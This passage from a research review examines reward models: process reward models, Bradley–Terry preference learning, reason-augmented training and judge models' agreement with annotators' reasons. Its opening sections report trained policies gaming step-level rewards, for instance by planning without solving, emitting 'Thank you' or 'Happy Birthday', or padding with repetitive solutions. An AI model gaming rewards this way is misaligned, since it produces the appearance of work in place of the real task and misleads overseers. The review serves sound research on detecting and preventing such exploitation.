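Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Stop Summation*, using a reward model trained only on the human labels in PRM800K. They trained a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 easier problems. When they rewarded it for the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Steps that plan or reflect tended to score well, while steps that attempt the mathematics risked a low score, so the policy learned to plan and reflect without solving the problems.

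Rewarding the lowest step score worked far better. The best saved version of the policy averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy rewarded only for correct answers, and it learned about three times as fast. But around training step 270, this policy also began to exploit the reward, giving replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no reply. Policies exploited the reward in every run that relied on step scores alone.

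Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model scores each step without information about whether anything follows. "Thank you" is not a mathematical error and does no harm as an opening. Step labels record whether a step is acceptable but not that a solution has to reach an answer, presumably because no annotator expected to need that rule. A policy that exploits this takes advantage of a gap in the labels, which is a different failure from a reward model ignoring what the annotators marked.

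Checking the final answer on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average score across five benchmarks to 53.3%, although about 90% of that improvement came from one benchmark. In a run with another base model and twice the weight on the step scores, the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check, and training then collapsed despite the answer checks.

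Other papers report similar problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that split their work into more and more steps, put it all in one step, or fail a problem and then append a different one that is already solved. In *H²R* (2026), 34.2% of incorrect responses earned high scores for their reasoning until a rule set the reward to zero whenever the final answer was wrong. Remedies like this one need known answers for at least some of the problems.

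### Are they "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues' data fit poorly with their conclusion that current process reward models work as "fluency detectors" rather than as checks on reasoning. Changing the distance in Jeff's question from 3 miles to 8 leaves the solution just as fluent, so a model that responded only to fluency would not lower its score. Edits like this cut Qwen's score by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45.

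The scores changed little when GPT-4o reworded the steps, but this is only partial evidence against calling the models fluency detectors. It shows that the scores don't depend much on particular words or on wordiness. However, GPT-4o writes fluently, so its reworded steps were probably about as fluent as the originals, and a fluency detector would have scored them the same. A better test would be to add broken grammar and awkward phrasing to correct solutions and see whether their scores fall.

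Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, take the opposite approach and remove the prose. They trained step-scoring models on different parts of a solution and used each one to guide Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which proposed five possible next steps at a time and kept the one with the highest score. The results below are for scorers built on DeepSeek-Math-7B.

| What the scorer reads | GSM8K | MATH |
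|---|---|---|
| (no scorer) | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| Prose and formulas | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Formulas only | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| The latest formula only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| All steps so far and the plan for the next, without its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

The scorer that was given no prose, and so couldn't reward fluent writing, did about as well as the scorer that was given everything. Judging a plan in words before the calculation hardly helped. When Ma and colleagues used another base model, removing the prose again made little difference. So the useful signal in these scores can come entirely from the mathematics. A scorer that is given prose may still respond to it, as the Skywork-1.5B policy's reworded solutions suggest.

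More accurately, these models detect many local errors and contradictions, with blind spots that vary by model, but are poor at judging whether a solution makes progress toward an answer. For example, the Qwen policy's one-sentence answer earned full marks because it contained nothing to object to. It had too little prose for good writing to explain the score.

### Human labels or automatic ones?

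Most of the models in the edit tests learned largely from automatic labels, so human labels can't explain their failures. The tests also don't show that human labels would have prevented those failures. Cheng and colleagues show that a policy can exploit a reward model trained on human labels, but they did not run the same experiment with automatic labels.

The closest comparison of human and automatic labels is in PRMBench, where Song and colleagues tested the same human-label model, Pure-PRM-7B, alongside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on automatic labels. On a score that combines accepting good steps with rejecting bad ones, the models got 65.3 and 65.5, while people got 83.8. The models were also close on each of the benchmark's three main categories. This suggests that the source of the labels matters less than one might expect, but the models also started from different versions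 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on different solutions. Some of the altered solutions in PRMBench come from the PRM800K training set, which may have helped Pure-PRM-7B because it had trained on the originals. On ProcessBench, which has no such overlap, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was well ahead, at 73.5 to 57.5.

For a fair comparison, researchers could train two copies of the same base model on the same solutions, one with human step labels and the other with automatic ones. They could then test both models with the edits from PRM-BiasBench and EST-PRM, combining the step scores in the same way. If only the model trained on automatic labels missed the false assumptions, the cause would be the labels. If both missed them, the more likely causes would be the base model's ability or the lack of explanations in the step labels of what is wrong with a step.

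## Scalar reward models: what they learn from preferences, with and without reasons

A step label shows where a solution goes wrong, but annotators who compare two chatbot answers often record only which one they prefer. A scalar reward model has to learn from many such choices what makes an answer good.

### What one choice can teach

The Bradley–Terry loss comes from a simple model of how people choose. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, that model gives each answer a hidden positive strength. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If an answer's strength is e raised to its score r, this becomes

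P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability when the annotator prefers A.

Only the gap between the two scores affects how well a reward model fits a preference. If the model gives m points for each error avoided and n points for every extra 90 words, the gap on the Moon pair is m + n. Weights of 5 and −2, which would penalise length, therefore fit that pair as well as weights of 3 and 0.

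A cue that the model learns early can also slow its learning of other cues. Each training step widens the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. The value of 1 − P is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.05 when the gap is 3. If length alone has already produced a gap of 3, the training signal for accuracy is only about a tenth as strong as it was at zero.

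Other kinds of pairs can separate the two weights. If annotators prefer a correct 90-word answer to a wrong 180-word one, the gap is m − n, and training raises m and lowers n. If they judge two correct answers of different lengths equally good, the gap should be zero, so n should be too. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses such ties, choosing the ones expected to most reduce reliance on spurious features.

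The annotator's note would also help, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If the answers differ in four ways, it takes two more bits to identify which difference decided the choice. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model compensates for the missing information by using patterns across similar pairs.

The preference for longer answers is weak in real data, but a policy can magnify it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always preferring the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, a set of rated conversations with people from 38 countries. A reward model given only which answer was longer would fit PRISM best by scoring that answer about 0.31 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.577/0.423. With β at 0.1, the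 best policy would then multiply the odds of the longer answer over an otherwise equal shorter one by 22.

Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which two methods of removing length from the scores lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer.

### What reward models memorise

To find out what reward models pick up from human choices, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each pair of answers was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Their measure of memorisation is

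memorisation = average P when the pair was in training − average P when it was held out

where P is again the probability of the person's choice. If P is 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.40 without it, the model has memorised that pair. If P is 0.95 and 0.93, it could have learned the answer from other pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. Twenty-one chatbots wrote PRISM's first round of answers, while one model wrote all of Community Alignment's. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's scores from features of the answers and the user, and used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution to the prediction of P for training pairs, P for held-out pairs, and memorisation.

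| Group of features | PRISM: training / held-out / memorisation | Community Alignment: training / held-out / memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.45 | (one model) |
| How strongly people preferred the answer | 0.35 / 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.38 / 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 / 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.04 |
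| Facts about the user | 0.06 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.50 / 0.19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

The paper doesn't state the scale of these numbers, so they are best read as relative sizes.

In PRISM, the most important feature was which chatbot had written each answer, which an annotator would probably not give as a reason for preferring it. The reward model never saw the chatbots' names, but it could recognise their styles. It ranked the 21 chatbots much as the users did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85), so the cue works well on average. It works badly when a usually weak chatbot gives the better answer, and the reward model tended to get such pairs right only after training on them.

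In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this feature of how the data were collected. I think this conclusion is too strong. The models' inputs didn't include anyone's education or recruitment date, and if these people had less predictable preferences, the models would also do badly on their held-out pairs.

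The case that the models over-extend length and compliance is stronger. Both groups of features mattered about twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs. That would be true of any general rule, good or bad, but the exceptions the models had to memorise suggest that they applied these rules too broadly. In PRISM, the heavily memorised pairs were often ones where the user chose a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. On new pairs, they tended to favour the longer or more compliant answer.

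Verhoeven and colleagues also criticise the models for memorising pairs where people had a strong preference rather than close calls, which would be more useful to memorise. For PRISM, this is partly because the training loss they used accounted for preference strength. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it.

These reward models have only one billion parameters, and the researchers trained them for three passes through the data even though accuracy was best after one. A partial repeat with three billion parameters gave similar results. The paper acknowledges that its findings are associations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a more direct test. It edits an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, then checks whether the reward model gives the higher score to the version people prefer.

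### Features that predict choices, and the reasons people gave

Some people in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. The reward models above were not given these explanations, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations with features found automatically in the data.

Movva and colleagues' method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active per pair. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Their method found over 1.5 times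 as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method that compresses preferences into written principles.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model and 0.5 for guessing. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31.

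Preference labels can mislead when they come without reasons. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An annotator could have explained the irrelevance in a few words. A reward model trained only on the choices might give answers lower scores for emphasising sustainability even when someone asks about it.

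Movva and colleagues had a language model check, for 5,000 pairs, whether the written explanation matched any of the pair's active features. It did for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when they used four random inactive features. That is encouraging, because the method had never seen the explanations. But active features describe how the answers differ, and people explaining a choice naturally mention differences, whether or not those differences decided it. The result therefore doesn't show that the features caused the choices, or that a reward model relies on them. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether accuracy or length decides a case like the Moon pair.

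Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the features when they represented the answers differently, and many of their features were near-duplicates. Movva and colleagues, however, got similar features on one dataset when they changed the representation or the random seed.

Changing the training data gives stronger evidence that a reward model learned one of these preferences. Movva and colleagues identified the Chatbot Arena pairs in which visitors most clearly chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed.

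*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested reasons on the reward model itself. GPT-4o suggested why the model had scored one answer above another. The researchers then added the suggested quality to the lower-scoring answer to see whether its score rose, and removed it from the higher-scoring one to see whether its score fell. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. Smaller models reached 38% to 48% after training on which suggestions had passed. Some failures may be due to clumsy edits, but a plausible explanation of a score is still weak evidence of what the score was based on.

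### Building the reason into the reward

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that uses the reason directly to train a scalar reward model for robots. The reward model compares trajectories, which are records of what a robot observes and does. Suppose the robot picks up a large red box in every preferred trajectory and a small blue one in every rejected trajectory. As with accuracy and length, we can't tell from the choices alone whether size or colour matters.

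ReCouPLe works as follows:

1. A language model whose parameters stay fixed turns the task description into a vector θ (a list of numbers) and the reason into a vector ψ.
2. A network turns the trajectory into a vector φ of the same length. This network is the only part that training changes. The reward is φ · θ, the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

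   φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

4. Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward into r_reason and r_rest. The Bradley–Terry loss then applies to r_reason alone, so the part that matches the reason has to account for the preference.
5. A second term limits how much the remainder can contribute. The strict version penalises (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))², which pushes the two remainders to be equal. The looser version only asks the gap in r_reason to be larger than the gap in r_rest, and adds the ordinary loss on the whole reward.

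A further term stops the reason's part from taking over the whole reward.

For example, let ψ be (1, 0) and θ be (0.8, 0.6). If trajectory A is (2, 1), it scores 1.6 on the reason and 0.6 on the rest, for a total of 2.2. If trajectory B is (1, 3), it scores 0.8 on the reason and 1.8 on the rest, for a total of 2.6. B has the higher total, although A scores higher on the stated reason. If the annotator prefers A, strict training widens A's lead of 0.8 on the reason and shrinks B's lead of 1.2 on the rest.

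Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for two of the tasks and always blue for the other two. The test swapped the colours, making it a conflict test. One baseline was a separate Bradley–Terry model for each task, and another was a single model trained on all the tasks. A third, RFP, adapts *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), in which people say what features matter as well as which item they prefer. RFP adds a second Bradley–Terry loss on how well each trajectory matches the reason, but does not limit the influence of other features. The table averages the reported accuracies on the colour-swapped tests.

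| Method | State data, 2 tasks | State data, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, no reasons | 68.5% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| One model, no reasons | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| RFP | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

Models trained on images without reasons often followed colour, which is why several averages are below 50%. Strict ReCouPLe had the best average, or tied for it, in every setting. Most of its advantage comes from limiting the remainder. Without that term, accuracy with state data and two tasks fell from 87% to 73%, about the same as with no reasons. Similarly, in the experiments on highlighted words, drawing attention to the right evidence did little to stop a model from also using something else.

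With state data and four tasks, however, reasons added only 1.4 points. The colours differ between tasks, so training on all four together already weakens the link between colour and the right choice.

The cube experiments also do not show whether the meaning of the reason mattered. Every pair came with the same reason, "the cube is larger", so ψ was always the same vector. A meaningless phrase would also have given the tasks a common direction, but no baseline used one. Using 16 paraphrases raised accuracy on the two-task picking test from 82% to 87%, but the paraphrases all describe the same fact.

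A second set of tasks provides better evidence because the reasons varied from pair to pair. Hwang and colleagues paired one background colour with the preferred trajectory in training and another with the rejected one, then swapped the colours for the test. One model trained on both tasks without reasons scored 37% on pushing an object and 23% on pushing it past a wall. The looser version of ReCouPLe scored 79% and 90%. In a separate test on a task new to the models, accuracy was 55% without reasons and 66% with the strict version.

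No person wrote these reasons. The cube tasks used a fixed phrase, and in the other tasks a program sampled the reason from the components of the known reward, favouring those that contributed most to the preference. The reasons were therefore true by construction. But people leave out valid reasons, and under the strict version a model would learn to ignore whatever they left out. If the annotator of the Moon pair also valued A's extra detail, training on the note about the Earth's shadow would teach the model to give that detail no weight.

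ReCouPLe may not need many reasons, which would matter if people had to write them. The strict version still scored 78% on the two-task picking test when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons.

### Reasons for preferences between texts

Scalar reward models for chatbots usually learn from preferences alone, even when annotators have also written their reasons. For example, Wang and colleagues trained scalar models on HelpSteer3-Preference with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that has no term for the written reasons.

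Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, found a way to add reasons to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula:

r(answer) = β · log( policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it )

Just and colleagues add a term for the reason:

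loss = DPO loss − γ · log P(reason | question, both answers, which one won)

The setting γ controls how much the reason counts. Like an explanation placed after the answer, the reason can affect later answers only through training.

They report that this needs as little as a third of the data ordinary DPO needs and makes the policy less verbose. When the reasons mentioned conciseness, the policy's answers became much shorter, which suggests the content of the reasons had some effect.

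However, language models wrote these reasons to explain choices annotators had already made, so the reasons may not be the annotators' own. A model asked why answer A won on the Moon question might write that A is more thorough. Training on that reason would strengthen the preference for length that the annotator's own note could have corrected.

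## Do judge models give the annotators' reasons? Measurements on HelpSteer3

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so researchers can compare them with the reasons people gave for the same pair of answers. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset (HelpSteer3) makes this possible on a large scale. For each pair, Wang and colleagues had three annotators comment on both answers and explain which was better. The pairs cover general conversation, programming, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks, and about 36,000 are for training.

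In early 2026, three groups used these comments to test judge models (generative reward models and ordinary chat models prompted to compare two answers). Their results seem to conflict at first. By one measure, even the best models recover only about 40% of the annotators' reasons, but by another, the best model misses the reason in fewer than 6% of its correct verdicts.

### How MetaJudge counts recovered reasons

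The 40% figure comes from MetaJudge, a method developed by a different group, Wang and colleagues, who work mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team. They took 250 pairs from each of the four domains and had GPT-5 merge the three annotators' comments on each pair into one list of separate reasons. They told it to keep only specific faults, drop points on which the annotators contradicted each other, and add no criticisms of its own. They kept pairs with three to seven reasons (4.37 on average) and checked 93 of the lists against the original comments.

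The model under test then lists its own five main reasons, followed by its verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, compares the two lists and scores each human reason from 0 to 1 according to how fully one of the model's reasons expresses it. Vague remarks earn nothing. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, because otherwise a broad complaint such as "B is inaccurate and ignores the instructions" could earn credit several times. Over N pairs,

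rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ (total match score for the pair / number of human reasons for the pair)

The total is the highest that any one-to-one matching of the two lists can give. A model that recovered every human reason for every pair would score 1.

### The same verdict for different reasons

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips. The user wants the ads to suggest playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100". OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both preferred answer B, as the annotators did. The table shows which of the annotators' four reasons each model gave.

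| Annotators' reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

So o3-mini scored 0 out of 4 and o3 scored 3 out of 4. o3-mini's reasons included B's emojis, its clear label on each ad and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters. They did not include the ads' actual lengths, whereas o3's reasons included the fact that at least two of A's ads had 110 to 120 characters.

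The annotators' reasons are questionable too. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only because of their hashtags. The user also didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, and A's ads contain fewer than 100 words altogether.

The last reason in the table is a fault in B, the answer the annotators preferred, so it cannot explain their preference. Another of the paper's examples, about a television series, also lists a fault in the winning answer. The lists therefore contain the faults that annotators noticed, whether or not they supported the verdict, and a model that listed only the reasons for its verdict would lose marks.

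### What the models scored, and how stable the scores are

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. Most agreed with the annotators' verdicts between 76% and 82% of the time, but the models' rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to just under 0.4. Rationale consistency was almost 50% lower for o3-mini than for o3.

For nine of the models, they also measured rationale consistency on 207 pairs of creative-writing answers, which other annotators had compared.

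| Model | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.288 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The two rankings are similar, with a correlation of 0.85. Changing the model that compared the lists also made little difference. When DeepSeek R1 compared them, the scores typically changed by 0.006, and DeepSeek's own models did not score noticeably higher.

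These checks support the ranking, but not every detail of it. GPT-5 wrote the lists for HelpSteer3 and came first there. For creative writing, Gemini 3 Flash tidied up the lists and GPT-5 came third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 may be better judges of fiction, but GPT-5 may also have had an advantage on HelpSteer3 because it worded the reference lists.

Some individual matches are also doubtful. In a programming example, the annotators complained that answer A turns off all imports instead of only the unwanted ones. A model wrote that A doesn't mention adjusting imports by hand. The paper counts this as a match, although it is a different complaint.

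### How well would a person score?

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the reasons a person would recover, so it is hard to say whether 0.36 is low. A person would probably score well below 1, because each list combines three people's comments.

In one example, a user claims that a British politician admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. The combined list has three complaints about the losing answer: it speculates without evidence, fails to reject the false claim, and digresses about metaphors. In the comments that the paper prints, one annotator made only the first complaint, and another made the first and third. Under the scoring used for the models, these two annotators would have got 1 out of 3 and 2 out of 3. GPT-5 got 3 out of 3.

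Researchers could estimate the human score from the existing data by building each list of reasons from two annotators' comments and counting how many the third annotator also gave. If people recovered about 40%, the best models would already match the annotators' reasons as well as the annotators match each other's. A human score of 80% would put the models far below that level. Wang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude, without this figure, that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

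Models can also score low when they give good reasons that no annotator wrote down. When one user asked for a list of moves for a video-game character, answer B misspelled the character's name and introduced the list as "novelists" instead of "movelist". A Qwen3 model pointed out both errors but got no credit for either, because the annotators had listed other faults. It scored 1 out of 3.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" for models that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term is a poor fit because it usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, and nothing in these results suggests that. A model that gives vague reasons may just be bad at finding faults.

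### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, asked for less. They looked only at correct verdicts and checked whether the model had named what decided the comparison. Their measure is

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose reasons fail the check / all correct verdicts

They illustrate it with a user who froze during a presentation. Answer A is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list, while answer B is cold and clinical. If the reference reason for preferring A is its empathy and a judge model prefers A for its bullet points, the verdict is correct but fails the check.

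Gemini 3 Pro identified the decisive factors in a reference explanation, then checked whether the judge model's assessment explicitly named them. The table gives some of the HelpSteer3 results. "Thinking" means the judge model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
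| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The models' accuracy varies by less than seven points, but the highest rate of spurious correctness is more than ten times the lowest. The two models with the highest rates are specialised reward models, whose developers trained them to get the verdict right.

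Lai and colleagues report that thinking reduces spurious correctness. It did for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking on all three benchmarks they used.

### Gemini 3 Pro as author, judge and contestant

Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6% calls for particular caution because the same model also prepared the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it compiled them from the three annotators' comments. For the other two benchmarks, RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference, it was given only which answer was better and had to infer why. So when Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge model, they compared its reasons with explanations it had written, and it also determined whether they matched.

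The paper's own results suggest that this helped Gemini 3 Pro. Every other model tested had a higher rate of spurious correctness on PPE-Preference than on RewardBench2. GPT-5 with thinking, for example, had rates of 6.9% and 3.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro had rates of 1.6% and 1.7%. Only 62.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts on PPE-Preference were correct, a lower share than for most of the other models, so it was not unusually good at the benchmark in other respects. The most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro tends to give the same reasons each time it sees a pair, whether or not the people who labelled the pair had those reasons.

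On HelpSteer3, the human comments limit this effect but don't remove it. The instructions required Gemini 3 Pro to accept the annotators' findings and follow the majority. When annotators disagreed, it had to prioritize objective errors over tone and style. So if an annotator chose an answer for its tone, the reference may contain someone else's reason.

Lai and colleagues checked the matching by having people decide whether Qwen3-14B's reasons agreed with the reference for 53 of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 of 0.904. But the check covered only Qwen3-14B's reasons, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is too lenient with its own. Other models agreed less with Gemini 3 Pro about what counts as a match on HelpSteer3, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.84, so a different judge might have produced noticeably different rates.

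They also accept that a verdict can have several good reasons and that a strict check could reject valid ones. They think this matters little because strong models rarely fail the check. The low failure rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this view, since neither model helped write the references. However, strong models may agree with each other about which reason sounds most important, which would keep their failure rates low even if the annotators had other reasons that the references left out.

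### Flawed critiques, and the contrast with mathematics

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* takes a third approach. A language model extracts the core arguments from the annotators' comments and from the judge model's assessment (its critique), leaving out minor complaints. It then measures their overlap with an F1 score, which here combines two shares:

- precision, the share of the model's core arguments that the annotators also made
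- recall, the share of the annotators' core arguments that the model also made

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When the researchers use this score in training, they count a critique as sound if its F1 is above 0.5, and they presumably used the same threshold here. On HelpSteer3, critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The paper's summary gives a range of 20–30%, which fits only the Gemini figure. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques.

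The researchers also had models solve competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and found that correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. They explain that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer because a mathematics problem has a huge number of possible answers, whereas a judge model has only two options and can be right by luck.

Suppose a judge knows which answer is better for 64% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the other 36%. It will be right 82% of the time, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was on HelpSteer3. Coin tosses account for 18 of those 82 points, so 22% of the judge's correct verdicts are lucky guesses. That is close to the 26.1% measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real models don't guess this way, but the example shows that a high rate of flawed critiques doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies on length, format or some other unlisted cue.

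The contrast with mathematics is probably smaller than it looks. The mathematics test accepted any valid reasoning, however unusual, while the HelpSteer3 test compared a model's reasons with those that particular annotators had written. A valid criticism that no annotator made therefore counted against the model. Right answers with faulty reasoning are also common on harder mathematics problems, as Zheng and colleagues found with Omni-MATH.

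To validate their measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared core arguments, but with only 36 when it judged the critiques without the annotators' comments. The smaller GPT-5 mini agreed with 42 and 24. So the annotators' comments contain information that these models could not supply themselves. But the sample is small, and Gemini's true rate of agreement when comparing core arguments could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If it is close to 81%, matching errors could account for a large part of the critiques counted as flawed.

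### Why the figures differ so much

Some models appear in more than one study, though the studies' measures differ in several ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 12.4% of its correct verdicts in *R-Align* and on 26.1% in the study of critiques. GPT-5 missed almost two thirds of the annotators' reasons by MetaJudge's count, but GPT-5 with thinking failed the *R-Align* check on only 11.7% of its correct verdicts.

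| | Rationale consistency | Spurious correctness | Flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | recover every fault on the list | name the decisive reason | make mostly the same core arguments |
| Verdicts included | all | correct ones | correct ones |
| Who prepared the HelpSteer3 reference | GPT-5, from annotators' comments | Gemini 3 Pro, from annotators' comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from annotators' comments |
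| Who judged the match | Qwen3 Plus | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Human check | 93 lists of reasons | 53 matches | 49 critiques |

The Moon question shows how one assessment can get three different results. Suppose the annotators comment that B is wrong about the Earth's shadow, that B never mentions the Moon's orbit, and that A is a little wordy. A judge model's assessment favours A because B is wrong about the shadow, and because A is more detailed and better organised.

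- **Rationale consistency.** The model recovered one of three reasons, so it scores 0.33 on this pair.
- **Spurious correctness.** The mistake about the shadow decided the comparison and the model named it, so it passes.
- **Flawed critiques.** If the wordiness is too minor to count, the annotators have two core arguments and the model has three, with one in common. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique counts as flawed.

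These results are all valid. Identifying everything three annotators noticed is much harder than identifying the main point, and only the F1 score penalises a model for making extra arguments.

Wang and colleagues argue that breaking comments into separate reasons makes the matching simpler and more reliable than comparing whole critiques. That seems right, but it gives minor faults the same weight as decisive ones. Spurious correctness is the best suited of the three measures to finding out whether a model noticed what mattered most to the annotators. Its weakness is the reference, which should come from the annotators themselves or from a model that takes no further part in the test. Annotators could provide it with little extra effort by marking which of their reasons decided their preference.

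The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025, so the figures don't show how well the judge models of late 2026 would do. Stronger models mostly did better on all three measures, which suggests that current ones would miss fewer of the annotators' reasons. How high rationale consistency can rise also depends on how much the annotators agree with each other.

### A missing reason may still have been used

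All three measures compare what a model wrote with what people wrote, so they measure the agreement gap and can't show why the model reached its verdict. Suppose the annotators preferred B because A never names the product. A model that preferred B for the same reason, but left it out of its five reasons, would score worse than a model that listed the missing name but actually preferred B for its tidy layout.

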